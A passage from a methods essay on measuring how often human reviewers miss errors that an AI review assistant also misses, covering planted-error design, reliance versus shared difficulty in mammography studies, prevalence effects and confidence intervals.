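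Mahmud found, for example, that six of 120 supposedly faulty chip designs were equivalent to the correct version and had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six accounted for half of the bugs that the 12 models appeared to miss.

In Nguyen and colleagues' procedure, the second model checks whether an edited passage is well formed, whether the paper contains evidence to judge it by, whether the edit contradicts that evidence, and whether it is only a typo. One of the researchers then examined 40 of the errors that passed these checks and judged 33 valid, two invalid and five ambiguous. The doubtful share, 7 in 40 (17.5%), is about as large as the 16.7% of errors that the six pooled models missed, so some of the edits counted as misses may not have been real errors. Xi and colleagues did better, with 57 valid errors out of 58. The remaining one could not be identified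 from the paper alone.

Deletions need an extra check, because the missing information may survive in a footnote or an appendix.

The original work can also contain natural errors. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), which planted security flaws in code from GitHub, assumed that the code had no natural flaws, so it counted any that an assistant found as false alarms. Xi and colleagues reduced this risk by using papers that had already passed peer review at a major conference. Zubeldia and colleagues had a panel of models and calculation software judge the assistants' comments on the clean copies, so that a correct comment on a natural error did not count as a false alarm.

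### Removing traces of the editing

A reviewer may catch a planted error because the edit looks odd, without understanding what is wrong. Teo and colleagues asked people to rate 50 of the contradictions that a language model had written into papers. The raters judged that 34% did not fit the surrounding sentences and that 8% sounded obviously AI-generated. *BuggyMLE* (2026), a collection of bugs planted in machine-learning code, gives each bug a realism score from 1 to 5. The lowest-scoring bugs are open sabotage, with invented comments to justify it, while the highest-scoring ones resemble honest mistakes.

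Some traces of a planted error are easy to overlook. In Zietsman's second experiment, the descriptions at the top of the functions originally stated the conventions that the code broke, so Claude only had to compare the two. In the third, one function contained an unused line that imported a tool for handling time differences. After Zietsman removed the line, one assistant caught the error in two runs out of five, down from all five. Gemini had opened the files containing the correct specifications, so Zietsman had to repeat its runs without access to them. Planting errors in a published paper poses the same problem, since anyone who finds the original online can compare it with the altered version.

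One way to look for traces of editing is to train a classifier to tell edited work from unedited work. McAleese and colleagues did this with bugs that OpenAI's contractors had inserted into code, and found that small models did poorly but larger ones did better. That result is hard to interpret, because the larger models may have detected the bugs themselves rather than signs of editing. Adding harmless edits to the comparison code would help to distinguish these two explanations.

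### OpenAI's critic experiment

McAleese and colleagues' 2024 study is an early large-scale example of these steps. They trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to critique code. Contractors inserted bugs into ChatGPT's answers and described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. These descriptions later helped other contractors judge the critiques.

The contractors could run a critic on the edited code as they worked, and they had to check that it missed each new bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI did not enforce this rule strictly, but the rule made the bugs noticeably subtler for both critics and researchers.

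The inserted bugs were more severe on average than the bugs that human raters had already caught in ChatGPT's answers, and harder for people to spot. But they are not a fair sample of natural errors, since they depend on what contractors could invent and a critic could overlook. Because of this mismatch, one version of CriticGPT, trained mostly on inserted bugs, learned not to report many types of error that were rare among them.

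CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught considerably more of the inserted bugs than contractors did. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each answer. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and also because they sometimes lacked specialist knowledge.

Some contractors received CriticGPT's critique as a pre-filled draft. They often kept or deleted its comments, but less often added their own. This is a discouraging sign, because reviewers in this set-up catch what the critic has missed by adding comments, although there may sometimes have been nothing to add.

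For bugs that human raters had found, contractors using CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive critiques than contractors working alone, but their critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. They reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT, so they seem to have been better at removing its false alarms than at finding bugs it had missed. But the ratings apply to whole critiques, and McAleese and colleagues did not separate out the bugs that CriticGPT had missed, so their results don't give a conditional miss rate.

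### Keeping only the errors that the assistant missed

The contractors' rule is to run the assistant first and discard every error it catches. This is attractive for measuring the conditional miss rate because only the errors the assistant misses count towards it. A good assistant misses few errors, and reviewers' time is too expensive to spend on the ones that don't count.

This would be harmless if the assistant always gave the same output for the same work. The surviving errors would be exactly those in the bottom row of the table, and the experimenters could still calculate the joint miss rate if they recorded how many errors they had discarded.

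But a language model's output can vary from run to run. Some of the errors the assistant misses in a trial run are ones it almost always misses, while others are ones it usually catches. If it runs again for the actual review, it will catch many of the second kind, so the errors it misses both times are unusually hard for it. If *a* is the chance that the assistant misses a particular error, a single run weights each error among the misses by *a*, and a trial run followed by a new run weights it by *a*².

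In the 200-error example, suppose that the assistant's chances of missing a hard error (68%) and an easy one (4%) are the same in every run, and that the reviewer's miss rates are as before. The expected results then depend on which errors the experimenters keep:

| Errors kept for the review | Number | Assistant's miss rate in a new run | Conditional miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All errors** | 200 | 20% | 70% |
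| **Missed in at least one of three trial runs** | 66 | 51% | 79% |
| **Missed in a single trial run** | 40 | 58% | 79% |
| **Missed in all of three trial runs** | 16 | 68% | 80% |

The conditional miss rate rises from 70% to 79% or more, although neither checker has changed. The joint miss rate is distorted more, rising from 14% to 46% if the experimenters keep the errors from a single trial run and ignore the ones they discarded.

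Selection can also make the conditional miss rate look too low if the assistant's most persistent misses are errors that the reviewers know well, as aviation engineers know the fuel bug.

How much this matters depends on how much the assistant's output varies. If it always or never misses each error, *a* is 1 or 0, *a*² equals *a*, and the bias disappears. Mahmud's results come fairly close to this. Three models each gave five verdicts on every design, and a model's five verdicts all agreed in 93–94% of cases. Zietsman's assistants were also mostly consistent, but one caught a particular bug in only two of five runs.

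Xi and colleagues used a filter of this kind, discarding an error if the model that wrote it rated it too easy or found it in one attempt. Only 7% of GPT-5's errors survived. When GPT-5 later searched the finished papers, it caught 31% of its own surviving errors, partly because of random variation and partly because the later test used a more generous rule for what counted as a catch. Xi and colleagues expected repeating the filter to remove only a few more errors.

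Filtering also makes comparisons between assistants unfair. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) examined language tests from which researchers had removed the questions that a particular model could answer. The remaining questions could be unfairly hard for other models built on the same base, and the ranking of models sometimes changed. Mahmud set aside 22 designs that at least half of the 12 models had got wrong. For a similar reason, these designs were meant as a target for future models, not as a fair test of those 12.

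It is safest to choose the planted errors before looking at the assistant's output, and to keep the ones it catches. The experimenters can then run the assistant once, save the output and show the same output to every reviewer who works with the assistant. If the reviewers won't have time for all the errors, the experimenters can drop a random share of those the assistant caught in the saved run, and record how many they dropped. They shouldn't drop all of them, because reviewers would then see an assistant that never catches a planted error, and might soon stop trusting it.

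## Running the review so that shared difficulty and reliance can be told apart

In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, people read ultrasound images with an AI's help. When the AI overlooked an abnormality, the readers also missed it 70% of the time. This does not necessarily mean that the AI misled them, because the reviewer in the 200-error example also missed 70% of the errors that the assistant missed, and that reviewer never saw the assistant's output.

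A high conditional miss rate can have two causes. One is *shared difficulty*, which means that the same errors tend to be hard for both checkers even when neither sees the other's output. The other is the *reliance effect*, the change in the reviewer's miss rate caused by seeing output in which the assistant flagged no error.

The two causes call for different remedies. If the problem is shared difficulty, telling reviewers not to trust the assistant will achieve little, because they would miss the same errors without it. *Computer Aided Detection*, a handbook chapter on cancer screening by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, recommends improving the tool on the cases that people tend to miss, which is the remedy that Strigini and colleagues' model favours. If the problem is reliance, the way people use the tool has to change. For example, readers could mark everything suspicious before the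 software shows its own marks.

### Four ways to run the review

To separate the causes, experimenters have reviewers check the same errors under different conditions, or *arms*:

| Arm | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| **Alone** | The work only |
| **Output first** | The work and the assistant's output together |
| **Output after** | The work only, until the reviewer has recorded a decision, then the output, with a chance to revise |
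| **Alert removed** | The same as "output first", except that the experimenters have deleted some of the assistant's correct alerts at random |

The alone arm measures shared difficulty. The experimenters run the assistant separately, sort the planted errors into those it caught and those it missed, and compare the reviewers' miss rates on the two groups. These reviewers haven't seen the assistant's output, so reliance can't explain the difference.

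Comparing the alone arm with the output-first arm, on only the errors that the assistant missed, gives the reliance effect. The errors are identical in both arms, so their difficulty is too. If chance decides which reviewers go into which arm, the reviewers should also be equally good on average. The conditional miss rate in the output-first arm is then a sum of three parts:

*conditional miss rate = miss rate alone on errors the assistant caught + shared difficulty + reliance effect*

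A good assistant misses few errors, so both comparisons may have only a handful of cases. Experimenters can create more cases by removing some of the assistant's alerts. Suppose reviewers miss 5% of certain errors when they see the alert, 30% when the experimenters have removed it, and 20% when working alone. Removing the alert raises the miss rate by 25 points, but only 10 of those are a reliance effect. The other 15 are the help the alert gives compared with having no assistant. Without results from reviewers working alone, the experimenters couldn't tell the two apart.

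Removing alerts measures the effect of reliance only for errors the assistant can catch. The effect may be different for errors it really misses. For example, if an error is so hard that no reviewer finds it alone, the assistant's failure to flag it can't lower the detection rate.

Removing many alerts also makes the assistant look less reliable, which can change how reviewers work. Alberdi and colleagues describe an experiment by Zheng and colleagues in which seven radiologists read mammograms (breast X-rays) with marks that the experimenters had manipulated. When the marks became less accurate, the radiologists missed more cancers in unmarked areas.

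Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, approximated the alert-removed arm by inventing the AI's results. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart, first without AI and then three times with the invented results. For four patients with lung cancer, the invented result was "normal". The radiologists missed 2.7% of these cancers without AI and between 21% and 33% with it, depending on how the experimenters presented the results. Shared difficulty does not explain the additional misses, because the radiologists found nearly all of these cancers without AI.

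But four X-rays and five radiologists are a small sample for an estimate. One of the researchers also chose the AI's answer for each image instead of assigning it at random, and the session without AI always came first.

### Twenty cancers that the software missed

*Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) provides enough data to separate shared difficulty from reliance. The study followed up a British trial of R2 ImageChecker, software that marks suspicious places on a mammogram. In that trial, 50 readers judged 180 cases with and without the marks, and the marks had no significant effect on average accuracy. Alberdi and colleagues wanted to know how often readers fail when the software fails, but the software had missed only about 16 of the trial's 60 cancers.

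They therefore put together a new set of 60 cases, including 30 cancers, of which the software had missed 20. On 11 of the missed cancers it had marked only the wrong places, and on the other nine it had marked nothing. Twenty readers judged the cases with the marks and recalled only 52% of the women with cancer for further tests. To find out whether the software or the difficulty of the cases explained this low rate, the researchers had 19 other readers judge the same cases without the marks.

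The first three rows below restate their results as miss rates, and the last row is the weighted average of the two rows above it:

| | Cancers | Missed without the marks | Missed with the marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Software marked the cancer** | 10 | 10% | 19% |
| **Software marked only other places** | 11 | 34% | 47% |
| **Software marked nothing** | 9 | 54% | 79% |
| **All cancers the software missed** | 20 | 43% | 61% |

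The conditional miss rate with the marks was 61%. Readers without them missed 10% of the cancers that the software caught and 43% of those it missed, so shared difficulty accounts for 33 points. The marks raised the second figure from 43% to 61%, so the reliance effect is another 18 points. (Strigini and colleagues' *t*, the difference between the readers' two miss rates with the marks, is 42 points, more than twice the reliance effect.)

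The reliance effect was largest where the software marked nothing, at 25 points, compared with 13 where it marked the wrong places. The software placed many false marks, so readers may have learned that an unmarked image was probably normal.

Some of these cancers may have been impossible to see. The researchers told six of the most experienced readers from the group without marks where each of the 30 cancers was and asked them to look again. Based on their answers, the researchers judged that six cancers were probably undetectable, all among the 20 that the software had missed. Readers missed the other 14 about 38% of the time without the marks and 53% with them. Shared difficulty falls to 28 points and the reliance effect to 15, so the undetectable cancers explain only a small part of either.

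A more serious weakness is that the researchers did not randomly assign readers to see the marks. They added the group without marks only after seeing the first results, using readers who had not yet seen the cases. They describe the two groups as equivalent in experience and qualifications, but 12 of the 20 readers with marks were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without.

The first row of the table is another reason for caution. Even where the software had marked the right place, readers with the marks missed 19% of cancers, compared with 10% for readers without them. That difference was not statistically significant, and false marks elsewhere on the image may have distracted the readers who saw them. But if these readers were more reluctant to recall anyone, and this added 9 points to their miss rate on every kind of cancer, the reliance effect would be about 9 points instead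 of 18.

The original trial is better evidence that the effect exists, because the same readers judged every case both with and without the software's marks, in random order. Alberdi and colleagues later analysed 5,839 of the readers' written reports. With the software, readers were less likely to notice a cancerous feature the software had not marked, or to consider that feature malignant. They were more likely to notice features it had marked, which helps explain why the average accuracy barely moved. So the reliance effect in the follow-up was probably real, but its size is uncertain.

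### Showing the output before or after the search

People often suggest reducing reliance by having reviewers search before they see the output. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, compared this with showing the image and the output together. Twenty people without medical training looked for cancers that Kunar had pasted into mammograms. In each condition they saw 1,000 images, 100 of them with a cancer. The output was a red box, which surrounded 60 of the cancers, appeared in the wrong place for 20, and was absent for the other 20. Kunar decided which cancers got a box, so the ones without a box should have been no harder to find than the others.

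People who searched first missed 21% of the cancers, compared with 29% for people who saw the boxes from the start. But the improvement came from images with the box in the wrong place. When there was no box, the order made no significant difference. A developer whose assistant has left no comments is in the same situation, so showing the output later may not help with errors the assistant silently missed, which matter most for the conditional miss rate. People who searched first also missed more of the correctly boxed cancers, 11% compared with 6%.

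Kunar also let people search each image first and then choose whether to see the boxes. People asked to see them on only 34% of the images. They raised fewer false alarms than people who always saw the boxes, but missed more cancers.

People who search first may search less carefully if they know that help is coming. Kunar cites eye-tracking work by Du-Crow and colleagues, in which readers who expected the software's marks looked at less of the image on their first pass than readers with no software. An experimenter who used the first decisions in the output-after arm in place of a separate alone arm would therefore overestimate how many errors people miss by themselves. Including an alone arm avoids this mistake, and comparing its decisions with those first decisions shows how much expecting help matters.

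The output-after arm can also help explain how reliance works. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, describe several possibilities. A person may search less, may notice something suspicious but dismiss it because the software did not mark it, or may demand stronger evidence from the start because the software will give a second opinion. If reviewers often record an error and then withdraw it after seeing the output, they are treating the lack of a flag from the assistant as evidence against the error. Requiring them to justify withdrawals might help with that, but it would not help if they had searched less in the first place, and the extra paperwork could leave them less time to search.

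### How many items should contain an error

Experimenters have to decide what share of the programs, papers or X-rays will contain an error. Putting errors in half of them gives experimenters many errors to count without wearing out the reviewers, but people miss things more often when those things are rare. Kunar describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

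Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the same effect in a hospital. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists, who had agreed to take part but did not recognise the added cases. Cancers still made up only about 1% of the cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of them later read all 100 cases in one sitting, they missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the hospital were found by all six.

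The comparison is imperfect because the radiologists knew in the second sitting that they were in an experiment. But the researchers argue that people would, if anything, try harder with what they believe are real patients.

The share of flawed items can also change the reliance effect. Kunar reports that in an experiment by Drew and colleagues, wrongly placed marks did more harm when targets were rare. Half of the cases in Alberdi and colleagues' follow-up were cancers, so that study could have understated both the reviewers' miss rate and the reliance effect in routine screening.

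Planting errors in a realistic share of programs may require too many programs. If one program in a hundred contains an error and the assistant misses 20% of errors, experimenters need 20,000 programs to obtain 40 errors that the assistant missed. Spreading the planted errors over months of ordinary work, as Evans and colleagues did, makes this more feasible but requires a safeguard. They kept the added cases out of the official records, and an experimenter who plants bugs in live code would need to stop them from reaching users. When a realistic share is impossible, using the same share in every arm at least keeps the comparison fair.

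Practice items matter too, because reviewers learn from them how often to expect an error. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 290 people on a crowdsourcing platform looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. A fifth of the images that needed labels showed a cancerous cell. People also saw feedback images, for which they immediately learned the right answer. When half of the feedback images showed cancerous cells, instead of a fifth, people missed fewer of the cancerous cells in the images that needed labels but raised more false alarms. An experimenter who trains reviewers on practice programs that all contain bugs may therefore get an unusually low miss rate.

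What reviewers are told about the error rate can matter as much as the real rate. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) tested this with an AI model as the reviewer. The model checked short financial briefs with nine figures each, and could look up the correct figures one at a time. According to its instructions, each lookup took three minutes and a missed error wasted ten hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

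When Lijo gave the reviewer the true error rate, it behaved much as this calculation suggests. It usually checked nothing at 2% and always checked everything at 10% or more. Lijo then gave it 40 briefs, 12 of which contained a wrong figure, but told it that only 3% did. It looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews and let through nine of the 12 wrong figures. When told the true rate of 30%, it caught all 12. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure, so the false error rate caused misses only by reducing how much the reviewer checked.

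People may not calculate so strictly, but they also adjust their effort. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* describes two studies by Reed and colleagues in which radiologists read 30 chest X-rays, half of them abnormal. They spent 8–10 seconds on each normal image when told that nine were abnormal, and 17–18 seconds when told that 22 were. But Mallett, Fanshawe and colleagues note in *Do prevalence expectations affect patterns of visual search and decision-making* that in earlier eye-tracking studies of chest X-rays, readers looked longer when they expected more abnormal images, with no difference in accuracy.

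### What to tell the reviewers

If reviewers know that the assistant will miss an unusual number of errors, they may stop trusting it, and the experiment will no longer measure how they use it at work. Alberdi and colleagues faced this problem because their set contained 20 software misses, while the readers had met only about five in each set of 60 cases in the earlier trial.

The researchers hid the change by keeping other features of the set familiar. It had the usual 60 cases, including 30 cancers, only five more than the most in any of the trial's sets. The software correctly marked ten cancers, just below the earlier range of 11–13, so readers still regularly saw it succeed. It also left about the same share of normal cases unmarked as before. All 20 readers had taken part in the trial and knew the software as a sensitive tool, and nobody told them it would do worse this time.

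The disguise seems to have worked on some readers. Of the ten who answered a questionnaire afterwards, four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful than in the trial. The other ten did not return it, so it is unclear how many readers noticed. The result applies to readers who trust a tool because of its past record. If the same tool performed this badly for months, they would probably learn to trust it less.

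As a cover story, Bernstein and colleagues told the radiologists that the study was comparing several AI programs. They also gave a truthful figure for the invented AI's overall accuracy. One radiologist suspected that the real subject was his or her own behaviour, so the researchers left that person out of the analysis. Asking reviewers at the end what they thought the study was about reveals such cases.

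General warnings about the assistant may do less than experimenters hope. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, told some participants that the software's marks could cause them to miss a cancer. This mild warning had no effect, but a stronger one that included an instruction to ignore the marks reduced false alarms and misses on images where the mark was in the wrong place. When only a tenth of the images contained a cancer, however, the strong warning reduced false alarms but not misses.

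Lijo also warned the AI reviewer to treat claims about the error rate as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the 3% figure unverified but still checked nothing. It is therefore best to give reviewers the same information about the assistant they would have at work, and to word it identically in every arm that sees the output.

When the assistant finds nothing, it should also show this the same way it does in ordinary use. ImageChecker left the image unmarked, while Bernstein and colleagues' invented AI displayed the word "Normal", which an experimenter also read aloud. *The message matters* tests this difference by comparing software that gives a verdict on every mammogram with software that gives a message on only some. A code-review assistant that posts "no issues found" may influence a developer differently from one that posts nothing.

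### Scoring catches and false alarms

A reviewer can reject a flawed item without having noticed the error in it. In the British mammography trial, Alberdi and colleagues found that in about 13.5% of the correct decisions to recall a woman with cancer, the reader had marked a harmless feature and overlooked the cancer. If 13.5% of a reviewer's apparent catches are of this kind, a real catch rate of 60% would be measured as 69%.

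This may also explain an odd result in the follow-up. The experienced readers expected almost nobody to recall two of the cancers, and none of the 20 readers with marks did. But of the 19 readers without marks, six recalled one and four recalled the other. They may have seen real signs of cancer, or they may have recalled the right women because of the wrong features. Asking reviewers to say where each error is and what is wrong would settle such questions.

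Experimenters can set a stricter standard for what counts as a catch. Lijo counted a catch only if the reviewer replaced the wrong figure with the correct one. That rule makes sense for a financial brief that goes straight to a client, but it is too strict for a code reviewer whose job is to report bugs for someone else to fix.

The person who matches the reviewers' comments to the planted errors can introduce bias. As Lijo points out, a scorer who overlooks the same share of errors in both arms only makes the difference between them look smaller. A scorer who is more generous to one arm can create a difference where none exists. Scorers should therefore not know which arm a comment comes from. Hiding this takes care, because reviewers who saw the assistant's output may have copied its wording, which could reveal their arm.

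Planted errors alone don't measure how often reviewers object to sound work. A reviewer who rejected every program would have a conditional miss rate of zero but would be useless. Counting the comments that match no planted error isn't a reliable measure either, since some may point to natural errors. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) has a similar problem. It compares AI comments on 20 computer architecture papers with those of human reviewers, and counts an AI comment as a false alarm if it matches no human concern. Each paper had between 4 and 54 false alarms, but some could be real problems that the human reviewers overlooked.

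A study therefore needs clean items, which the experimenters have good reason to believe contain no errors. Evans and colleagues used mammograms of women who showed no sign of cancer for at least two years afterwards. For programs or papers, experimenters can use copies without planted errors, as Zubeldia and colleagues did. Each reviewer should see only one version of an item, because comparing two versions would reveal the error.

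Clean items show whether reviewers have become better at finding errors or just quicker to object. Evans and colleagues' radiologists missed fewer cancers when half of the cases had one, but they also raised false alarms on 27% of the clean cases, compared with 20% in ordinary work. That difference was not statistically significant, but it is consistent with their needing less evidence to call a case suspicious. In Bernstein and colleagues' experiment, the radiologists working without AI missed the four cancers only 2.7% of the time, but they also recommended follow-up for about half of the eight healthy patients whom the invented AI later called abnormal. Their low miss rate may partly reflect a readiness to order more tests.

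Clean items in Alberdi and colleagues' follow-up also showed a benefit when the software marked nothing. Among healthy women whose mammograms had no marks, readers with the software wrongly recalled 6%, and readers without it 12%. The absence of marks seems to have reassured readers about healthy women as well as about women with cancer. If a hospital told its readers to ignore missing marks, they might find more cancers, but they would probably also send more healthy women for unnecessary tests.

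## Estimating the conditional miss rate and its uncertainty

In the 200-error example, the reviewer missed 28 of the assistant's 40 missed errors, so the estimated conditional miss rate is 70%. Another 200 errors of the same kinds would give a somewhat different figure, so the experimenters should also report an interval. A good choice is the 95% Wilson interval. If *p* is the observed share (0.7), *n* is the number of errors behind it (40) and *z* is 1.96, the interval is:

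*(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)*

If reviewers miss 28 of the 40 planted errors that the AI assistant missed, the 95% confidence interval for the conditional miss rate is about 55% to 82%. If experimenters repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true rate.

The sample size for the conditional miss rate is the 40 errors that the assistant missed, not all 200 planted errors. Using 200 would give an interval of 63% to 76%, which is less than half as wide as it should be. The assistant caught the other 160 errors, so they provide no information about how often the reviewer misses what the assistant has missed, but they count towards the joint miss rate of 14%, which has an interval of 10% to 19%.

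Many textbooks teach a simpler interval, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. For 28 of 40 it gives 56% to 84%, so the choice hardly matters. But if the reviewer missed 19 of 20 errors, the simpler interval would run from 85% to an impossible 105%, while Wilson's runs from 76% to 99%. If the reviewer missed all 20, the simpler interval would shrink to the single point 100%, as if the true rate were certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 small tests of language models whose true accuracy they knew. With 100 questions, the simpler 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The coverage of Wilson's interval stayed close to its stated confidence level even in much smaller tests.

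### Why a better assistant makes the study harder

The experimenters control how many errors they plant, but the assistant's miss rate determines how many of those count towards the conditional miss rate:

| Errors the assistant missed | Interval around a 70% rate | Errors to plant if it misses 20% | If it misses 5% | If it misses 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **40** | 55–82% | 200 | 800 | 4,000 |
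| **100** | 60–78% | 500 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| **400** | 65–74% | 2,000 | 8,000 | 40,000 |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many planted errors. If the assistant's miss rate falls from 5% to 1%, the same precision takes five times as many, and reviewers then have more reason to trust the assistant.

Planting 2,000 errors is feasible, since Nguyen and colleagues' procedure produced more than 3,000. The main difficulty is having people review them all. At the speed of OpenAI's contractors, about 50 minutes per answer, reviewing 2,000 programs with one error each would take nearly 1,700 hours.

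### Two-stage sampling

The remedy is to run the assistant on everything but show the reviewers only part of it. Suppose the assistant checks all 2,000 errors and misses 100. The experimenters save its output, then give the reviewers all 100 missed errors and a random 100 of the 1,900 it caught. The reviewers miss 60 of the first group and 15 of the second:

| | Planted | Shown to reviewers | Reviewers missed | Weight | Estimated misses among all planted errors |
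|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Assistant missed** | 100 | 100 | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| **Assistant caught** | 1,900 | 100 | 15 | 19 | 285 |
| **All** | 2,000 | 200 | 75 | | 345 |

The conditional miss rate is 60%, with an interval of about 50% to 69%. This estimate is as precise as it would be if the reviewers had checked all 2,000 errors, but it took them a tenth of the work.

The reviewers missed 75 of the 200 errors they saw, or 37.5%, but this overstates their overall miss rate because the assistant had missed half of those 200, compared with 5% of the full set. Each error that the assistant caught had a 1 in 19 chance of being selected for the sample, so those selected are given a weight of 19. This gives an estimate of 345 misses in 2,000, or 17.25%. The joint miss rate is 60 ÷ 2,000, or 3%. If the assistant and the reviewers missed errors independently, it would be 5% × 17.25%, or about 0.86%.

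The weights also magnify chance variation. One more or one fewer miss among the caught errors changes the estimated total number of misses by 19, so the interval for the overall miss rate is wide, roughly 11% to 24%. Even at 24%, independent misses by the reviewers and the assistant would give a joint miss rate of only 1.2%, well below the observed 3%.

Medical researchers use the same method when one group is small and the other is large. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) applies it to an algorithm that searches the records of 3,336 patients for recurrent breast cancer. Doctors' notes are slow to read, so the method is to check every flagged patient's records but only a random sample of the rest. In the paper's simulations, weighting the sample removed much of the bias that came from treating the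 checked records as the whole set.

Tang and colleagues also point out that a rate from a fully checked group has no sampling error if researchers care only about that group. Likewise, the 60% rate has no sampling error for these 100 errors and these reviewers. The experimenters need an interval because they want to generalize to other errors of the same kinds.

Some errors can have a higher chance of selection than others, as long as the experimenters choose at random and know each error's chance. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which used an AI model to search police crash reports, over-sampled the reports on which the model was least certain and weighted each one by the inverse of its chance of selection. Experimenters could similarly over-sample caught errors of a kind they especially want to study.

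The assistant's output can vary between runs, so the experimenters must save the output they use to sort the errors and show reviewers that same output. In *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026), two versions of an AI code reviewer started from identical prompts, but one caught the planted bug in 15 of 24 reviews and the other in 20.

The disadvantage of two-stage sampling is that the reviewers see an unusually poor assistant. It normally misses 5% of errors, but half of those in the sample. If the reviewers notice and trust it less, the estimated conditional miss rate will probably be too low.

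The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) had people look for a letter T among similar shapes while a simulated AI drew a box around the shape it supposedly took for the T. Among people whose AI was right only half the time, those who overestimated its accuracy answered correctly in 67% of the cases it got wrong, compared with 85% for those who judged its accuracy correctly. Careless searchers may also be poor judges of accuracy, so this doesn't prove that trust caused the misses. In three further experiments by Matzen and colleagues, varying the AI's accuracy between 70% and 90% had no significant effect on how often people found a T when the AI had drawn no box. Reviewers might still respond to a much larger drop in accuracy, from missing 5% of errors to missing half of them.

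Experimenters can make the assistant look better by including more of the errors it caught. If the sample contains 100 errors the assistant missed, including 400 that it caught instead of 100 would lower its miss rate in the sample from 50% to 20%, but reviewers would have 500 errors to check instead of 200. Reviewers in the alone arm never see the assistant's output, so the smaller sample doesn't make the assistant look worse to them.

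### Why 200 judgements can be worth only 67

In most studies, several reviewers judge each error. Suppose that five reviewers each check the 40 errors that the assistant missed, and that 140 of their 200 judgements are misses. The rate is still 70%, but the Wilson formula with *n* = 200 would again give an interval that is too narrow. If one reviewer misses an error because it is hard, the other four will probably miss it too, so their judgements partly repeat the same information.

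Statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*:

*design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ*

Here *m* is the number of judgements per error, and ρ (rho) measures how similar the judgements of the same error are. It is 0 if reviewers agree about an error no more often than by chance, and 1 if they always agree. With five reviewers and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the 200 judgements are equivalent to about 67 independent ones and the interval is 58% to 80%.

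Adding errors therefore helps much more than adding reviewers:

| Errors | Reviewers per error | Judgements | Equivalent independent judgements if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **40** | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| **40** | 5 | 200 | 67 |
| **40** | 10 | 400 | 73 |
| **80** | 5 | 400 | 133 |

With 40 errors and a ρ of 0.5, even an unlimited number of reviewers would be worth no more than 80 independent judgements.

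*Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, which explains the formula for experiments on groups of students, reports that ρ is usually between 0 and 0.20. It can be much higher for planted errors. Alberdi and colleagues' 61% conditional miss rate comes from 20 readers judging 20 cancers. The interval would be 56% to 66% if those 400 judgements were independent, but about 45% to 75% if ρ were 0.5.

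### How a significant result disappeared

Kwon's experiment shows how much this correction can change a conclusion. Kwon planted defects in eight code files and had several versions of an AI code reviewer check each file three times. A version that made one pass over the code caught the planted defect in 14 of 24 reviews, and a version that made a second pass caught it in 22. Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two such counts, gave a p-value of 0.017, which researchers normally call significant. If the two versions were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur 1.7% of the time.

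But that test treats the 24 reviews as independent, even though the one-pass version caught the defect all three times in three files and never in two others. Its results imply a ρ of about 0.5, so its 24 reviews provide only about as much information as 12 independent ones.

Kwon therefore repeated the comparison with the file as the unit. Three files showed no difference between the versions, and the second pass did better in the other five. If the versions were equally good, each would be equally likely to do better in any one of those five files. The chance of the same version doing better in all five would then be 2 in 32, or 0.0625, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold.

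Even the raw difference of eight reviews came mostly from the first pass. Both versions received the same prompts for that pass, but the two-pass version caught the defect in 20 reviews and the one-pass version in 14. The second pass then caught it in two more reviews.

Kwon concludes that the experiment was too small to detect an effect, not that there was none. With eight files, even a version that did better on half of them and never did worse would reach significance only about 15% of the time. Kwon calculates that a useful follow-up would need 12 to 25 files, depending on the size of the effect, and that more reviews of the same eight files would not help. The experiment included no human reviewers, who probably vary more than repeated runs of one AI system, but having 30 people review the same eight programs would not increase the number of programs sampled.

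### Several errors in one document

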